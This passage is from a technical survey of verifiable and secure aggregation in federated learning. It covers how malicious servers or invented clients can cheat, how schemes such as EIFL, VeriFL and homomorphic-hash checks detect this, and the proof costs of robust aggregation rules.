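Later protocols make similar comparisons. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), the aggregator sends the model with an authentication tag through intermediate servers, and a user who receives differing tags stops taking part. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers that each compute the new model, exchange hashes and abort if the hashes differ. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold the model in secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing until enough are combined. Before any computation, one committee multiplies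 each difference between the copies by a public random number, so that errors are unlikely to cancel, and adds the results. The protocol aborts unless the checks succeed.

One still cannot assume that these checks are in place. *No More Guessing* (2026), which describes a new attack by a malicious server, assumes that clients apply the parameters they receive without verifying them. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) warns that secure aggregation does not automatically make the server behave consistently.

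### Invented clients

Secure aggregation hides D's update only if the server does not know the other updates. If A, B, C and E exist only on the server, it can subtract their sum, (−2, 8), from the total, (0, 10), to get D's update, (2, 2). *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that secure aggregation relies on the other participants being real, which users cannot verify. Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that a server could also favour devices it knows to be compromised.

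Invented clients defeat filters too. With four extra copies of E's update, five of the nine clients are dishonest. The cosine filter keeps all five copies, each with a similarity of 0.74, drops the honest client B at 0.21, and returns (−3.25, 3.13). A proof of correct computation would not reveal this, because the server has applied the rule correctly to a bad set of inputs.

Someone must therefore decide who counts as a client. Many protocols assume a public-key infrastructure, a service that links each public key to a participant. Gordon, Katz and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Client Verifiable Computation with Stronger Security Guarantees*, distinguish a trusted version, where one party generates everyone's keys, from a weaker one, where users generate and register their own. Pasquini and colleagues consider such a service enough to rule out the simple attack with invented clients, but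 this holds only if the registrar checks that each key has a separate owner. As *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes, a server may be able to generate and register many fake clients, and clients would then have to trust most of the other clients as well as the third party.

A consortium of hospitals can solve this by listing its members in the contract. Each hospital then signs its submissions, so everyone can see who took part in each round. Lesaignoux and colleagues also suggest group signatures for members that want to stay anonymous. A group manager issues the keys, and verifiers can confirm that some member signed without learning which one. Some variants also let verifiers detect when a member signs twice in one round. The server should not be the group manager, because the manager can issue as many keys as it likes. Zhang and Yu describe a related weakness in an earlier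 scheme where one client generates the encryption keys for all clients. If the server picks that client, it can pick an accomplice.

Fake clients are harder to rule out on phones, because the operator typically controls the app and the user accounts, and there is no outside list of real users to check against. Kairouz and colleagues suggest that phones with protected hardware could prove to each other that they run the correct program, which might preserve privacy even if the server controls many of the phones.

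Random selection of participants also helps if the server cannot rig it. In *Lotto* (2024), each client uses its secret key and the round number to compute a random value that decides whether it takes part, and the other participants verify this value. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) leaves the selection with the server but takes the randomness from a blockchain, so clients can check the choice.

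Honest random selection protects D's privacy much more than it protects the model. Suppose half of a large registered population is fake and each round has 50 clients. With random selection, the chance that the other 49 clients in D's round are all fake is 2⁻⁴⁹, or about two in a quadrillion. A server that picks the clients itself can make sure they are all fake. But even with random selection, half of an average round would be fake, which meets or exceeds the share of dishonest clients that any of the filters can tolerate.

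### Missing privacy noise

A malicious server can skip the privacy noise it is meant to add to the combined update, as Pasquini and colleagues note. Clients could each add a small part of the noise themselves, but invented clients weaken this protection too. In *Dealing Doubt* (2024), each of M participants adds noise with variance equal to the intended total variance divided by M − 1. With 101 clients, each client's noise has a tenth of the intended standard deviation. If the 100 clients other than D are invented and add no noise, D is protected only by its own.

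With several servers, clients don't have to trust any single one with the noise. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, three servers hold the noise as secret shares and verify the shares before adding them to the updates.

A single server can use a commitment to fix the noise before adding it. Before the round, the server commits to a secret number, say 37. After the clients have submitted their updates, a source outside the server's control publishes a random number, say 81. The noise generator starts from the sum, which is 18 if numbers wrap around at 100. The server could not have controlled this sum, and the clients cannot compute the noise because they do not know 37. The server then has to prove that it added this noise. The server still knows the noise, so this protects D from people who see the finished model, but not from the server.

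### The claim to be proved

Zhang and Yu define verifiability as the ability of one party to prove to the others that it has correctly performed the intended task. For a server that combines updates, the task has to be stated exactly. In each round, the following are public:

- the rule F and its parameters θ, such as the threshold and the clipping limit;
- the finalised input set, which is the agreed, closed list of updates that count in this round, in the form of commitments $c_1, \dots, c_n$;
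- the server's commitment $c_0$ to its secret random number s, and the public random number β;
- the combined update y.

The server must prove that there exist updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, a number s, and opening values $r_0, \dots, r_n$ such that

$$c_i = \mathrm{Com}(u_i; r_i)\ \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n, \qquad c_0 = \mathrm{Com}(s; r_0), \qquad y = F_\theta(u_1,\dots,u_n;\, s+\beta).$$

The opening values are random numbers that hide the content of each commitment. The conditions on the commitments require the updates to be the ones that the clients submitted. Without these conditions, the server would only have to show that *some* updates produce y, which is true of every output for plain averaging, the median and Krum. If the finalised set contains all five commitments, the server cannot prove that the result was (1.33, 1.33).

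Lesaignoux and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which have the form mG + oH, where m is the value, o is the opening, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. In a toy version with G = 2 and H = 3 that keeps only the remainder after division by 11, the value 2 with opening 5 gives 8, and so does the value 9 with opening 4. For any given commitment, every value has an opening that fits, so the claim above that suitable updates and openings exist would be true whatever the server did. In a real group, finding a second opening is infeasible for anyone who does not know how G and H are related. The proof must therefore establish that the server *knows* suitable updates and openings, not merely that they exist. Cryptographers call this property knowledge soundness.

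### Nine requirements

Even a flawless proof of this claim shows only that the computation is correct. The rest of the protocol must ensure that the claim uses the right public values.

1. A fixed public rule. The server announces F and θ before clients commit, and they settle every detail, including ties and rounding. Lesaignoux and colleagues convert all values to whole numbers because proofs about floating-point arithmetic are prohibitively expensive. An operator that wants to keep its threshold secret could commit to it in advance. Clients would then know that it had not moved, but not whether it was sensible.
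2. Binding inputs. Each client commits to its update and signs the commitment. If the rule weights clients by their number of examples, the commitment must include that number. The commitment must also hide the update, because with a plain hash anyone who guessed the update could confirm the guess.
3. An agreed complete set. The server and all clients work from the same list of commitments, and the server does not decide what is on it.
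4. Proof of execution. The server proves the claim above, and a server that made a false claim could pass the check only with negligible probability.
5. One output for all. Every client gets the same y and computes the new model from it. Training must also begin from a model the clients can check, for example one generated from a public random number. Each later model then follows from proven steps, and the server has no opportunity to slip in a crafted one.
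6. Freshness. Every signature and proof covers the session and the round number. The signature on D's old update is genuine, so a signature that covered only the update would not prevent a replay.
7. Confidentiality. The commitments and the proof reveal nothing about individual updates beyond what the result itself reveals. Some protocols hide the updates from the server too, and others only from the public and the other clients.
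8. Tolerance of dropouts. The round can finish without clients that disappear, and the server cannot declare a client missing as it pleases.
9. A stated consequence. Everyone knows in advance what happens if a check fails.

### The bulletin board and the end of a round

Lesaignoux and colleagues meet the third requirement with a bulletin board, a shared record that the clients and the server can write to and that any eligible verifier can read. It is append-only, so nobody can change or delete an entry. They suggest thinking of a blockchain. Together with the requirements above, a round would go as follows:

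1. The server posts the rule, the parameters, the round number and its commitment $c_0$.
2. Clients train and post their signed commitments until a deadline.
3. The round closes. The finalised input set consists of all validly signed submissions posted before the deadline.
4. The random source publishes β, and the server posts y with its proof.
5. Each verifier rebuilds the claim from the board, using every valid commitment, and checks the proof against it.

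The last step prevents the server from omitting inputs. If a verifier took the list of inputs from the server, it could check a correct computation on the wrong set. Given only A, B, C and E, for example, the cosine filter drops E and returns (1.33, 1.33), and the server could give a valid proof of that result.

An append-only board does not help much if the server runs it, because the server could show D a board that includes D's commitment and show everyone else one that does not. If each new entry includes a hash of all previous entries, two clients need to compare only one short value to know that they have seen the same history, but phones have no way to compare it without the server. Kairouz and colleagues propose an additional party or a public board that clients trust not to collude with the server.

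A blockchain spreads this trust over many parties without removing it. Korneev and Ramon cite one blockchain-based protocol that is robust if honest parties hold 70% of the stake, and note that other papers often do not state such assumptions clearly. The board also has to accept every client's entry, because losing D's commitment is no better for D than the server dropping D's update.

Clients that drop out before the deadline cause no problem because they are not in the set. Korneev and Ramon explain that a later dropout doesn't matter either if clients send everything in one message. In protocols with several steps, the remaining clients may have to help decrypt the sum. Some of these protocols need only some of the clients to do this, which lowers security but avoids starting again when a client drops out.

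A dishonest server could exclude a client's update by claiming that the client dropped out. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) counts a client as dropped out if its first message does not reach the server within a waiting time. This is reasonable in the paper's setting, where the server follows the protocol, but a dishonest server could lie about when the message arrived, because only the server knows. A public deadline for posting commitments would take this decision away from the server. Even then, the server could claim that it never received D's update, although D had posted its commitment, and nobody else could tell which of them was lying. D could prevent this by also posting the update on the board, encrypted so that only the server can read it. For a model with 1,663,370 parameters at four bytes each, this would add about 6.7 megabytes per client and round.

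### When a check fails

The simplest response to a failed check is for every client to keep the old model and stop training until the matter is settled. This works only if all honest clients reach the same verdict, which they do when they check the same proof against the same board. If the server signed an invalid proof, anyone can verify that evidence, so members of a consortium could take it to a court or an arbitrator. A missing proof is less clear evidence because the server may have crashed, so the protocol should set a deadline and treat a late proof as a failure.

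A server could bias its noise by pretending to crash. It learns the noise as soon as the random source publishes β, and if it could then restart the round with a new secret number, it could repeat the draw until it got a favourable result. A repeated round should therefore reuse the same inputs and the same randomness.

Dishonest clients can also cause failures. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, each client scales its update to a standard length before committing to it. If the server finds that a client has not done so, it aborts and publicly opens the faulty commitments. This discourages known members of a consortium from cheating, but an anonymous client could halt round after round. For secure aggregation, the protocol of Ma and colleagues instead removes the effect of misbehaving clients and finishes the sum, though it relies on the server to do this properly.

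Gordon and colleagues describe selective-failure attacks, in which a server learns secret information from whether clients accept its answer. For example, a server might craft an answer that clients reject only if a certain secret bit is 1. Some early schemes for checking outsourced computations fail completely under these attacks unless the clients repeat a computationally intensive setup after every rejected answer.

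### When the server colludes with a client

Any client the server invents colludes with it, so a protocol that is safe only without collusion offers little protection where client registration is weak. Gordon and colleagues found a limit, under specific conditions, to what any protocol can do in this case.

Gordon and colleagues built on *Multi-Client Non-Interactive Verifiable Computation* (Choi, Katz and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the problem. Several clients, each with its own input, want an untrusted server to compute a function of all the inputs. The clients never communicate with each other, and checking the answer should take less work than computing it. Gordon and colleagues constructed a protocol that is secure against either a malicious server or any group of malicious clients, as long as the server and clients do not collude.

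For collusion they proved that no such protocol can exist under these conditions:

- Each client sends the server one message during setup. After that, it sends one message and receives one reply per computation.
- Clients do not communicate with each other.
- The inputs must stay secret from the server.
- The protocol must work for every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

Collusion with a single client is enough, even if that client follows its instructions and only shares what it knows. Trusted setup, such as properly issued keys or shared random strings, does not help.

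Some leakage is unavoidable in this setting. Once the honest clients have sent their only message, the server and its accomplice can rerun the computation with different inputs for the accomplice. Suppose the rule is the median, E is the accomplice, and the honest clients sent 1, 2, 1 and 2 for the first parameter. If E tries −6, the median is 1, and if E tries 100, it is 2. The server and E now know the two middle values among the honest clients. Gordon and colleagues permit this leak in their definition of security, and the result still holds.

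Their proof considers two clients, one whose input is a program and one whose input is data. The server returns the program's output on that data. A server that colludes with the second client can run the program on any data it likes, using only the first client's encoded message. If that message revealed nothing beyond the program's outputs, it would be a perfectly obfuscated program. Barak and others proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program in this way.

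Lesaignoux and colleagues nevertheless claim soundness against a server that colludes with clients, because their protocol falls outside these conditions. Their server reads all updates in the clear, so it learns nothing more by colluding with clients. Gordon and colleagues note that when inputs need not be secret, protocols can withstand any pattern of collusion by using SNARKs, which are short proofs that are quick to check but depend on stronger assumptions. The bulletin board also gives clients a common record. The server can still try other inputs for E in private, but it cannot get a result accepted unless it used the update that E committed to before the deadline. The protocol also only has to work for one particular filter, not for every function.

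Their claim also requires that the board be append-only and settle the input set unambiguously, and that each eligible client be able to submit only once per round. If the server might collude with a client over the length of its update, each client must also prove that it scaled the update correctly. Soundness guarantees only that the server applied the filter to the submitted updates. The filter itself works only if at most half the clients are dishonest.

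Armadillo, a secure aggregation protocol, hides clients' updates from a server that colludes with some of the clients, but it needs three rounds of messages per sum and computes only sums. It also assumes that the server follows the protocol, so clients cannot use it to check the result.

Under Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol, colluding with the server still gives an attacker one advantage. If clients send their updates to the server before the deadline, the server can pass them to E, which can choose its own update after seeing them. E needs to know that the other four updates sum to (6, 6) to force a plain average to (0, 2). Clients can keep this sum from E by posting their commitments first and sending their updates only after the input set has closed. This adds a step to every round, and if a client disappears between the two steps, the server cannot open its commitment.

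## Checking that a sum is correct

Under secure aggregation the server computes only the sum of the updates, and addition is the rule that clients can check with the least overhead. They add up short fingerprints of their updates and check that the total matches the fingerprint of the server's sum. Each client then divides the verified sum by n to get the average. Zhou (2026) points out in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* that weighted averages need only a small change. Each client multiplies its update by its weight before sending it and appends the weight as an extra parameter, so that the check also covers the total weight.

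### Hashes that add up

The ordinary hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts. With a linearly homomorphic hash, the hashes of two lists add up to the hash of their sum. Such a hash must also be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different lists with the same hash. The usual construction takes one public element of a mathematical group for each parameter, $G_1, \dots, G_d$, and computes

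$$h(u) = u_1 G_1 + u_2 G_2 + \dots + u_d G_d .$$

This is a Pedersen commitment to d numbers at once, without the random opening.

Take the toy group of remainders after division by 11 again, now with $G_1 = 3$ and $G_2 = 5$. A round with the five clients would go as follows:

1. Each client hashes its update, signs the hash and publishes it. A's hash is 3·1 + 5·2 = 13, which leaves 2. The others are 0 for B, 8 for C, 5 for D and 2 for E.
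2. The server returns the sum, (0, 10).
3. Each client adds up the published hashes and gets 17, which leaves 6.
4. Each client hashes the sum it received. The result is 3·0 + 5·10 = 50, which also leaves 6, so the client accepts the sum.

If the server had returned (1, 10), the hash would have been 9 and every client would have rejected it. But (5, 7) would have passed, because 3·5 + 5·7 is also 50. Anyone who knows the coefficients are 3 and 5 can see that adding 5 to the first parameter and subtracting 3 from the second leaves the hash unchanged. In a real group, such as a standard elliptic curve, the server cannot find a pair like (5, −3), because working out how $G_1$ relates to $G_2$ is infeasible (the discrete logarithm problem).

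### VerifyNet, VeriFL and LightVeriFL

Zhou credits VerifyNet (Xu et al., 2019) as the first protocol for verifiable aggregation. It combined homomorphic hashes with zero-knowledge proofs. According to Korneev and Ramon, each client's verification traffic in VerifyNet grows with the number of parameters. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* later re-examined VerifyNet's security because a real server might collude with others or replay old messages. VeriFL (2020) needs only one hash per client for the whole update, so its verification traffic depends on the number of clients, not the size of the model.

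*Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022), a correction by VeriFL's first author, explains a flaw in the original protocol. The hashes had no random part, so anyone who guessed an update could confirm the guess from its hash. If the server suspects that C sent either (1, 1) or (2, 2), the published hash of 8 shows that C sent (1, 1), because (2, 2) hashes to 5. The original protocol kept the hashes secret during aggregation but had to reveal them for the check.

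In the repaired protocol, clients hash their *masked* updates:

1. Each client commits to the random seeds from which it will generate its masks.
2. It sends its masked update, the hash of that masked update, and a signature on the hash together with the round number.
3. The server publishes the masked sum and all the hashes. Clients sign what they received, so that they can confirm that everyone has the same list.
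4. Clients open their commitments and use the seeds to remove the masks.

The hashes now reveal nothing useful, because a masked update looks random. The commitments in step 1 stop dishonest clients from changing their contributions after seeing the result. Guo proves the protocol secure even if the server is malicious and colludes with clients, as long as fewer than 2t − n clients are dishonest, where n is the total number of clients and t is the number needed to finish a round. With 100 clients and t = 67, this allows up to 33 dishonest ones. The proof does not cover poisoned updates, and the protocol does not prevent a dishonest client from choosing values so large that the sum wraps around. Guo mentions range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within set limits, as an inefficient remedy.

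LightVeriFL, by Buyukates and colleagues, also masks updates before hashing them. Its main improvement over earlier protocols is that when clients drop out, it recovers the total of the missing hashes in one step instead of reconstructing them one client at a time. Bottoni and colleagues criticise it for adding communication, because clients must share commitments to their hashes with each other before they send anything to the server.

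Hashing a long vector in a group is slow, so Guo's protocol checks a batch of rounds together. Any homomorphic hash allows this. Clients multiply each round's sum, and the matching total of hashes, by a random number chosen after the rounds are over. They add the results across the batch and hash only the combined sum. Without the random multipliers, the server could add (1, 0) to the sum in one round and subtract it in the next, and the two errors would cancel.

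Batching also delays detection. If the server tampers with the first of ten rounds in a batch, clients will train nine more times before anyone notices. They can go back to the last good model, but they can't undo the leak if the server used a crafted model to extract private data from their updates.

### A random vector instead of a group

The toy hash uses only ordinary multiplication and addition, so even a phone could compute it quickly for a large model. Its weakness is that the server knows the coefficients before it decides what to return. Several newer protocols keep the simple arithmetic but withhold the coefficients from the server.

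Let V be a vector with one random number for each parameter. Each client computes the inner product of V with its update, which means that it multiplies each parameter by the matching entry of V and adds up the results. Because

$$V\cdot u_1 + \dots + V\cdot u_n = V\cdot(u_1 + \dots + u_n),$$

the clients' products must add up to the product for the sum that the server returned. With V = (3, 5), the five clients get the following:

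| | Update | Product with V |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 13 |
| B | (2, 1) | 11 |
| C | (1, 1) | 8 |
| D | (2, 2) | 16 |
| E | (−6, 4) | 2 |
| Sum | (0, 10) | 50 |

A server that knows V in advance can add (5, −3) to the sum and return (5, 7), whose product with V is also 50. The check would pass, and the clients would compute an average of (1, 1.4) instead of (0, 2).

Now suppose the server has to return its sum before anyone knows V. It returns (5, 7), and V turns out to be (7, 2). The clients' products with V are 11, 16, 9, 18 and −34, which add up to 20. The product of V and (5, 7) is 49, so the clients reject the server's sum. In general, a sum with error δ passes only if V·δ = 0. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number R, this happens with probability 1/R for a random V, whichever error the server chose. Zhou sets R to the smallest prime above 2⁶⁰, so a wrong sum would pass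 about once in a billion billion attempts.

The modulus has to be prime, but secure aggregation often works modulo 2³². With that modulus, a server that added 2³¹ to one parameter would pass the check whenever V's entry for that parameter was even, which is half the time.

### How EIFL makes the vector arrive late

In Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, the clients derive V from the server's own answer. The protocol runs on top of ordinary secure aggregation:

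1. Clients sign their masked updates and send them to the server.
2. The server adds them up and returns the masked sum. It cannot remove the masks.
3. Each client hashes the masked sum with SHA-256 and uses the hash as the seed of a random number generator, which produces V. Clients that received the same masked sum get the same V without exchanging a message.
4. Each client computes its product $V\cdot u_i$, masks and signs it, and sends it to the server, which forwards it to the other clients.
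5. Through the server, clients exchange encrypted messages with the information needed to remove the masks. Each client unmasks the sum and the total of the products, and checks that V times the sum equals the total.

Any change to the masked sum gives a completely different V, so the server cannot choose an error to suit V even if it knows V. The server never learns the sum itself because only the clients can remove the masks. The check should also catch a server that sends different masked sums to different clients, because those clients would derive different values of V and their products would no longer add up.

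The server can still privately try wrong answers until one passes, because it can compute V for any answer before sending it. Each try has a 1/R chance of passing, so the server would need about R tries, not a search of the whole space of possible vectors as Liao and colleagues argue. A 60-bit modulus is therefore probably too small for EIFL, since a well-funded attacker could make 2⁶⁰ tries, while a 128-bit modulus would make the search infeasible. In Zhou's scheme, 60 bits are enough because neither of the two servers knows V, so neither can test answers in private.

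### A correct sum over the wrong clients

Both kinds of check establish that the server added up the updates of the clients on a list, but in most of these protocols the server effectively decides who is on the list. Suppose it leaves out E and returns (6, 6). With V = (3, 5), the products of A to D add up to 48, and so does 3·6 + 5·6. The check passes because the sum of the four updates is correct, but the clients don't learn why E is missing. A filter may have rejected E's update, E's connection may have failed, or the operator may not have wanted the update.

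The server can leave out an honest client in the same way. Without D, the sum is (−2, 8) and both sides of the check equal 34. Without C as well, the sum is (−3, 7) and both sides equal 26. The average is then (−1, 2.33), in which E's poisoned update has a weight of one third instead of one fifth.

In EIFL, clients stop if the list has fewer than t names on it. With five clients and t = 3, the server can still leave out any two. If it falsely lists client D as a dropout, D cannot prove otherwise without a public deadline and a record outside the server's control.

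A sum check also cannot show that a filter ran properly. An operator could publish the list of accepted clients and let everyone check the sum over that list. This would reveal which updates were rejected, information that operators prefer to hide, but clients still could not tell whether the filtering rule required those rejections. Liao and colleagues treat poisoned updates as a separate problem and assume that clients follow the protocol.

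### When a client helps the server

Liao and colleagues also assume that no client helps the server cheat, because they consider verification infeasible otherwise. In their protocol, one such client is enough to make a false sum pass the check. Suppose the server returns (5, 7) again and V is (7, 2), so the honest products add up to 20 but the check requires 49. The server tells E which error it introduced. E computes 7·5 − 2·3 = 29 and reports −5 instead of −34, which raises the total to 49, so the check passes.

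The result is the same as if E had sent (−1, 1), except that E can choose these values after everyone else has sent their updates. In Guo's repaired protocol, E can't do this because it has already signed the hash of its masked update and committed to its masks.

### Schemes that failed, and their repairs

Hahn, Kim and colleagues designed *VerSA* to avoid both a trusted setup and bilinear pairings, which are computationally heavy operations on elliptic curves. All clients hold the same secret vector V and must keep it from the server. If V leaks even once, the server can use the (5, −3) trick to defeat the check. An operator that runs a training app on a million phones could presumably learn V by enrolling a phone of its own. Zhou adds that VerSA has other known issues, citing a 2023 comment by Luo, Wang and Yan.

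*VFL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of shared secret. Clients encode their updates as points on polynomials, and they need a secret set of positions to recover the sum and verify it. Wang, Polato and colleagues (2024) note in *PriVeriFL* that this check works only if the server does not collude with any client. Zhou's scheme has the same weakness. Each of the two servers knows only half of the key that generates V, but every client knows the whole key, so one dishonest client can give either server the missing half. Zhou assumes that such collusion does not happen.

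Several schemes address the weakness of a shared secret. VCD-FL (2023) has clients agree on the secret only after the server has answered, but this requires direct channels between clients, which phones generally lack. EIFL avoids messages between clients by deriving V from the server's answer. A homomorphic hash needs no secret. Bottoni and colleagues give each client its own signing key. The server adds up the clients' signatures, and the total is a valid signature on the sum, which anyone can check against the clients' public keys. If a client leaks its key, the server can forge only that client's contribution.

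#### Replayed sums

The protocol that Bottoni and colleagues describe has a different flaw, which is that nothing ties a signature to a particular round. A client signs only the numbers in its update, and the verifier sees only the sum, the combined signature and the public keys. In round 7 the server could return the sum and signature from round 6, and the check would pass if the same clients took part in both rounds. The protocol also divides each update into ten blocks, and the server could swap two of them because clients do not sign the block number either.

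Adding the round number to each update as an extra parameter is not enough to fix this. With five clients, the extra parameter would add up to 25 in round 5 and 30 in round 6. Anyone can add and scale these signatures, so the server could return twice the sum from round 6 minus the sum from round 5, with a valid signature. The extra parameter would then be 2·30 − 25 = 35, the correct value for round 7. Guo's protocol prevents this by having each client sign its hash and the round number together with an ordinary signature, which nobody can add or scale. In *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each client instead hides in its update a value tied to the context, then encrypts the update. Three servers do the checking, so clients can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded.

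#### A broken scheme and one that rejected honest servers

*VOSA* was presented as a lightweight verification scheme that would still work when clients dropped out. It encrypts updates in a form that the server can add up without seeing them, and Zhou describes it as having one server and one collector. Wu and Zhang published an analysis of its security in 2024, and Zhou now lists VOSA as broken. Zhou proposes a different design with two servers instead of patching it.

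A check can also wrongly reject an honest server's sum. *On compeletness of EVP* examines a protocol by Eltaras and colleagues in which auxiliary organisations help to hide the updates. When clients drop out, the key for the check still includes their share but the sum does not, so an honest server fails the check. The repair is to recompute the key over the clients that contributed. The flaw matters because clients that see false alarms whenever someone drops out will soon ignore the alarms.

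#### Check values hidden in encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Veritas, a 2024 scheme, adds a way for the client to check the server's work by hiding test values among the data. In one version, a client with a value m encrypts something like $(v_1, m, m, v_2)$, where it already knows the correct results for $v_1$ and $v_2$. The server does not know which positions hold the tests. The client then verifies that the test results are correct and that the results for the two copies of m agree.

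*Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) breaks this scheme with an attack in which the server locates the tests under encryption. The server runs a comparison that marks positions with equal values and gets an encrypted (0, 1, 1, 0), which it can use without decrypting. It uses these marks to keep the correct results in the test positions and insert its own result everywhere else. The attack always works if the server can compute on the encrypted data without limit. A different attack on Veritas's second version also always works. A related attack on a 2024 scheme, which evaluates a secret function on hidden inputs, succeeds 70.2% of the time at settings meant to give 80-bit security.

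The repairs are only partial. Encrypting the positions under separate keys blocks the comparison, but a modified attack still succeeds with probability roughly one over the number of positions, which is far too high. Cheon and Jang also suggest limiting how much the server can compute on encrypted data, but the 2024 scheme already relied on such a limit, and they found an attack that stayed within it. A full proof of the encrypted computation would be sound but highly inefficient.

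This attack is less of a threat to sums, because an encryption scheme that allows only addition would probably not let the server make the comparisons the attack needs. Wang and colleagues use such a scheme, Paillier encryption, with homomorphic hashes and signatures. In the simpler version of their protocol, all clients share one decryption key, so a single client colluding with the server would let it read every update. In the other version, t clients have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

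### What a sum check costs

| Scheme | Clients | Parameters | Client time for the check | Extra data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, EIFL (2026) | 100 | 100,000 | 166 ms | 7.81 KB |
| Zhou, two servers (2026) | 1,000 | 20,000 | 18 ms | 8-byte tag |
| Zhou, two servers (2026) | 1,000 | 80,000 | 70 ms | 8-byte tag |
| Bottoni and colleagues (2025) | up to 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 s to sign, 10 ms to verify | 2.8 KB |

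These times come from different machines, and a phone would be slower than any of them. Liao and colleagues ran single-threaded Python prototypes on server-class processors, as did Zhou, while Bottoni and colleagues used a machine with 32 virtual processors. In the signature scheme, the number of clients barely affects the server's running time, and combining 1,000 clients' signatures took 15 ms.

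In EIFL, the check takes 166 ms, about 2% of the 8.8 seconds of computation that each client needs per round. Nearly all the rest goes into generating and removing masks. Of the 166 ms, 89 ms go to producing V and the product, 46 ms to verifying the other clients' signatures, and 31 ms to the final comparison. If the times keep growing in proportion to the model's size, the check would take about 1.7 seconds for the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters. The extra data do not grow with the model, but each client receives about 80 bytes for every other client, or about 78 KB in a round with 1,000 clients.

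Dropouts can require more communication than the check itself. If a client drops out after sending its masked update but before sending its product, the server must forward the whole masked update to all the other clients so that they can subtract it. At 100,000 parameters, this adds roughly 0.3 MB per missing client, about 40 times the normal traffic for the check. Liao and colleagues still found that EIFL used much less communication than VCD-FL at every dropout rate they tried.

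The inner product takes little compute mainly because it avoids elliptic curves. Liao and colleagues found VeriFL the slowest of the five schemes they compared, because its hash uses one. Zhou reports a similar gap at 80,000 parameters, where making and checking a tag took 70 ms in the two-server scheme and 259 ms in OPSA, which uses elliptic-curve operations and needs attested hardware. RVFL, which multiplies each update by a large random matrix, took about 105 seconds for each of the two steps.

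All of these checks work on whole numbers, so clients must round their updates first. When Bottoni and colleagues kept two decimal places, accuracy on a set of colour photographs in ten classes fell from 79% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Four decimal places were enough to match ordinary training. Liao and colleagues used 16-bit numbers. Their accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower on three image tasks, and training took 12 to 22 more rounds.

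## Which defences can be proved, and at what cost

To show that it ran a filter, the server must prove that the combined update is exactly the result of applying the agreed rule to the committed updates. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle cover any computation, but the computing resources it needs vary so much between rules that they largely determine which rules an operator could use.

### Turning a rule into a statement

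General proof systems typically work on an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p. The prover shows that it knows inputs and intermediate values that make every step correct. Additions take almost no work, because anyone can add Pedersen commitments to get a commitment to the sum. Each multiplication of two hidden numbers takes the prover some work. A comparison requires many multiplications, because numbers that wrap around have no order. For example, −1 and p − 1 are the same number.

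Suppose the rule accepts only updates of length 3 or less. For D's update, (2, 2), two multiplications give a squared length of 8, and the server has to prove that 9 − 8 = 1 is not negative. It writes the number in binary with a fixed number of digits, say 0001. It then proves that these digits make up the number and that each digit b is 0 or 1, by showing that b × (b − 1) = 0, which takes one multiplication per digit. For E's update, (−6, 4), the difference is 9 − 52 = −43, which wraps around to p − 43. That is far too large for four binary digits, so the server cannot complete the proof. Realistic values need about 32 digits. Some newer proof systems look values up in a precomputed table instead, which reduces the work for comparisons but doesn't eliminate it.

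The server can prove a division using a multiplication and comparisons. To show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, it proves that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 4. Cosine similarity also needs square roots, but Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid both the division and the square roots by squaring the inequality and multiplying both sides by the denominator. Because squaring removes the sign, they must also check that the inner product is not negative. Otherwise, an update pointing the opposite way would pass.

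A circuit also cannot skip steps based on hidden values, because the length of the proof would then reveal the decision. The server therefore has to compute both outcomes and select one with a hidden bit.

Floating-point numbers, which are used in training, combine all these difficulties, since each operation involves shifting, comparing and rounding. Provers instead use fixed-point numbers, multiplying every value by $2^\lambda$ and rounding the result. With λ = 8, the value 1.5 becomes 384. Its square is 147,456, which is 2.25 × 2¹⁶, so the multiplication has raised the scale from 2⁸ to 2¹⁶. Scaling back requires a division, but the server can usually put it off until the end because the numbers stay well below p. A sum of 1,663,370 products of 32-bit numbers needs about 85 bits, and p commonly has around 250.

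The fixed-point result differs slightly from the floating-point one, so the clients have to agree on the fixed-point version as the rule. The difference matters little for a threshold, because rounding it to the fixed-point grid moves it by at most $2^{-\lambda-1}$, which is less than 0.00001 for λ = 16.

### Counting the operations

The table gives rough counts of the work in a server's proof for n clients and d parameters. The last column uses 50 clients and the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, so nd is about 83 million. The counts leave out linking the inputs to the clients' commitments, which every rule needs.

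| Rule | Multiplications | Comparisons | With 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Norm limit, longer updates dropped | 2nd | n | 166 million and 50 |
| Cosine filter, fixed threshold | 3nd | 3n | 250 million and 150 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 2nd | nd | 166 million and 83 million |
| Krum, recomputing every distance | n²d/2 | n² | 2 billion and 2,500 |
| Krum, with a random check | 2nd | n² | 166 million and 2,500 |

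For the norm limit, the server squares every parameter and multiplies it by a hidden bit that keeps or drops the client. The cosine filter also requires inner products with the reference direction. Both rules decide once per client, so comparisons add little to the server's work. If the server also hides how many clients it accepted, it must prove a division for each parameter, which adds about 3.3 million comparisons. It can avoid this by publishing the count and letting clients do the division themselves.

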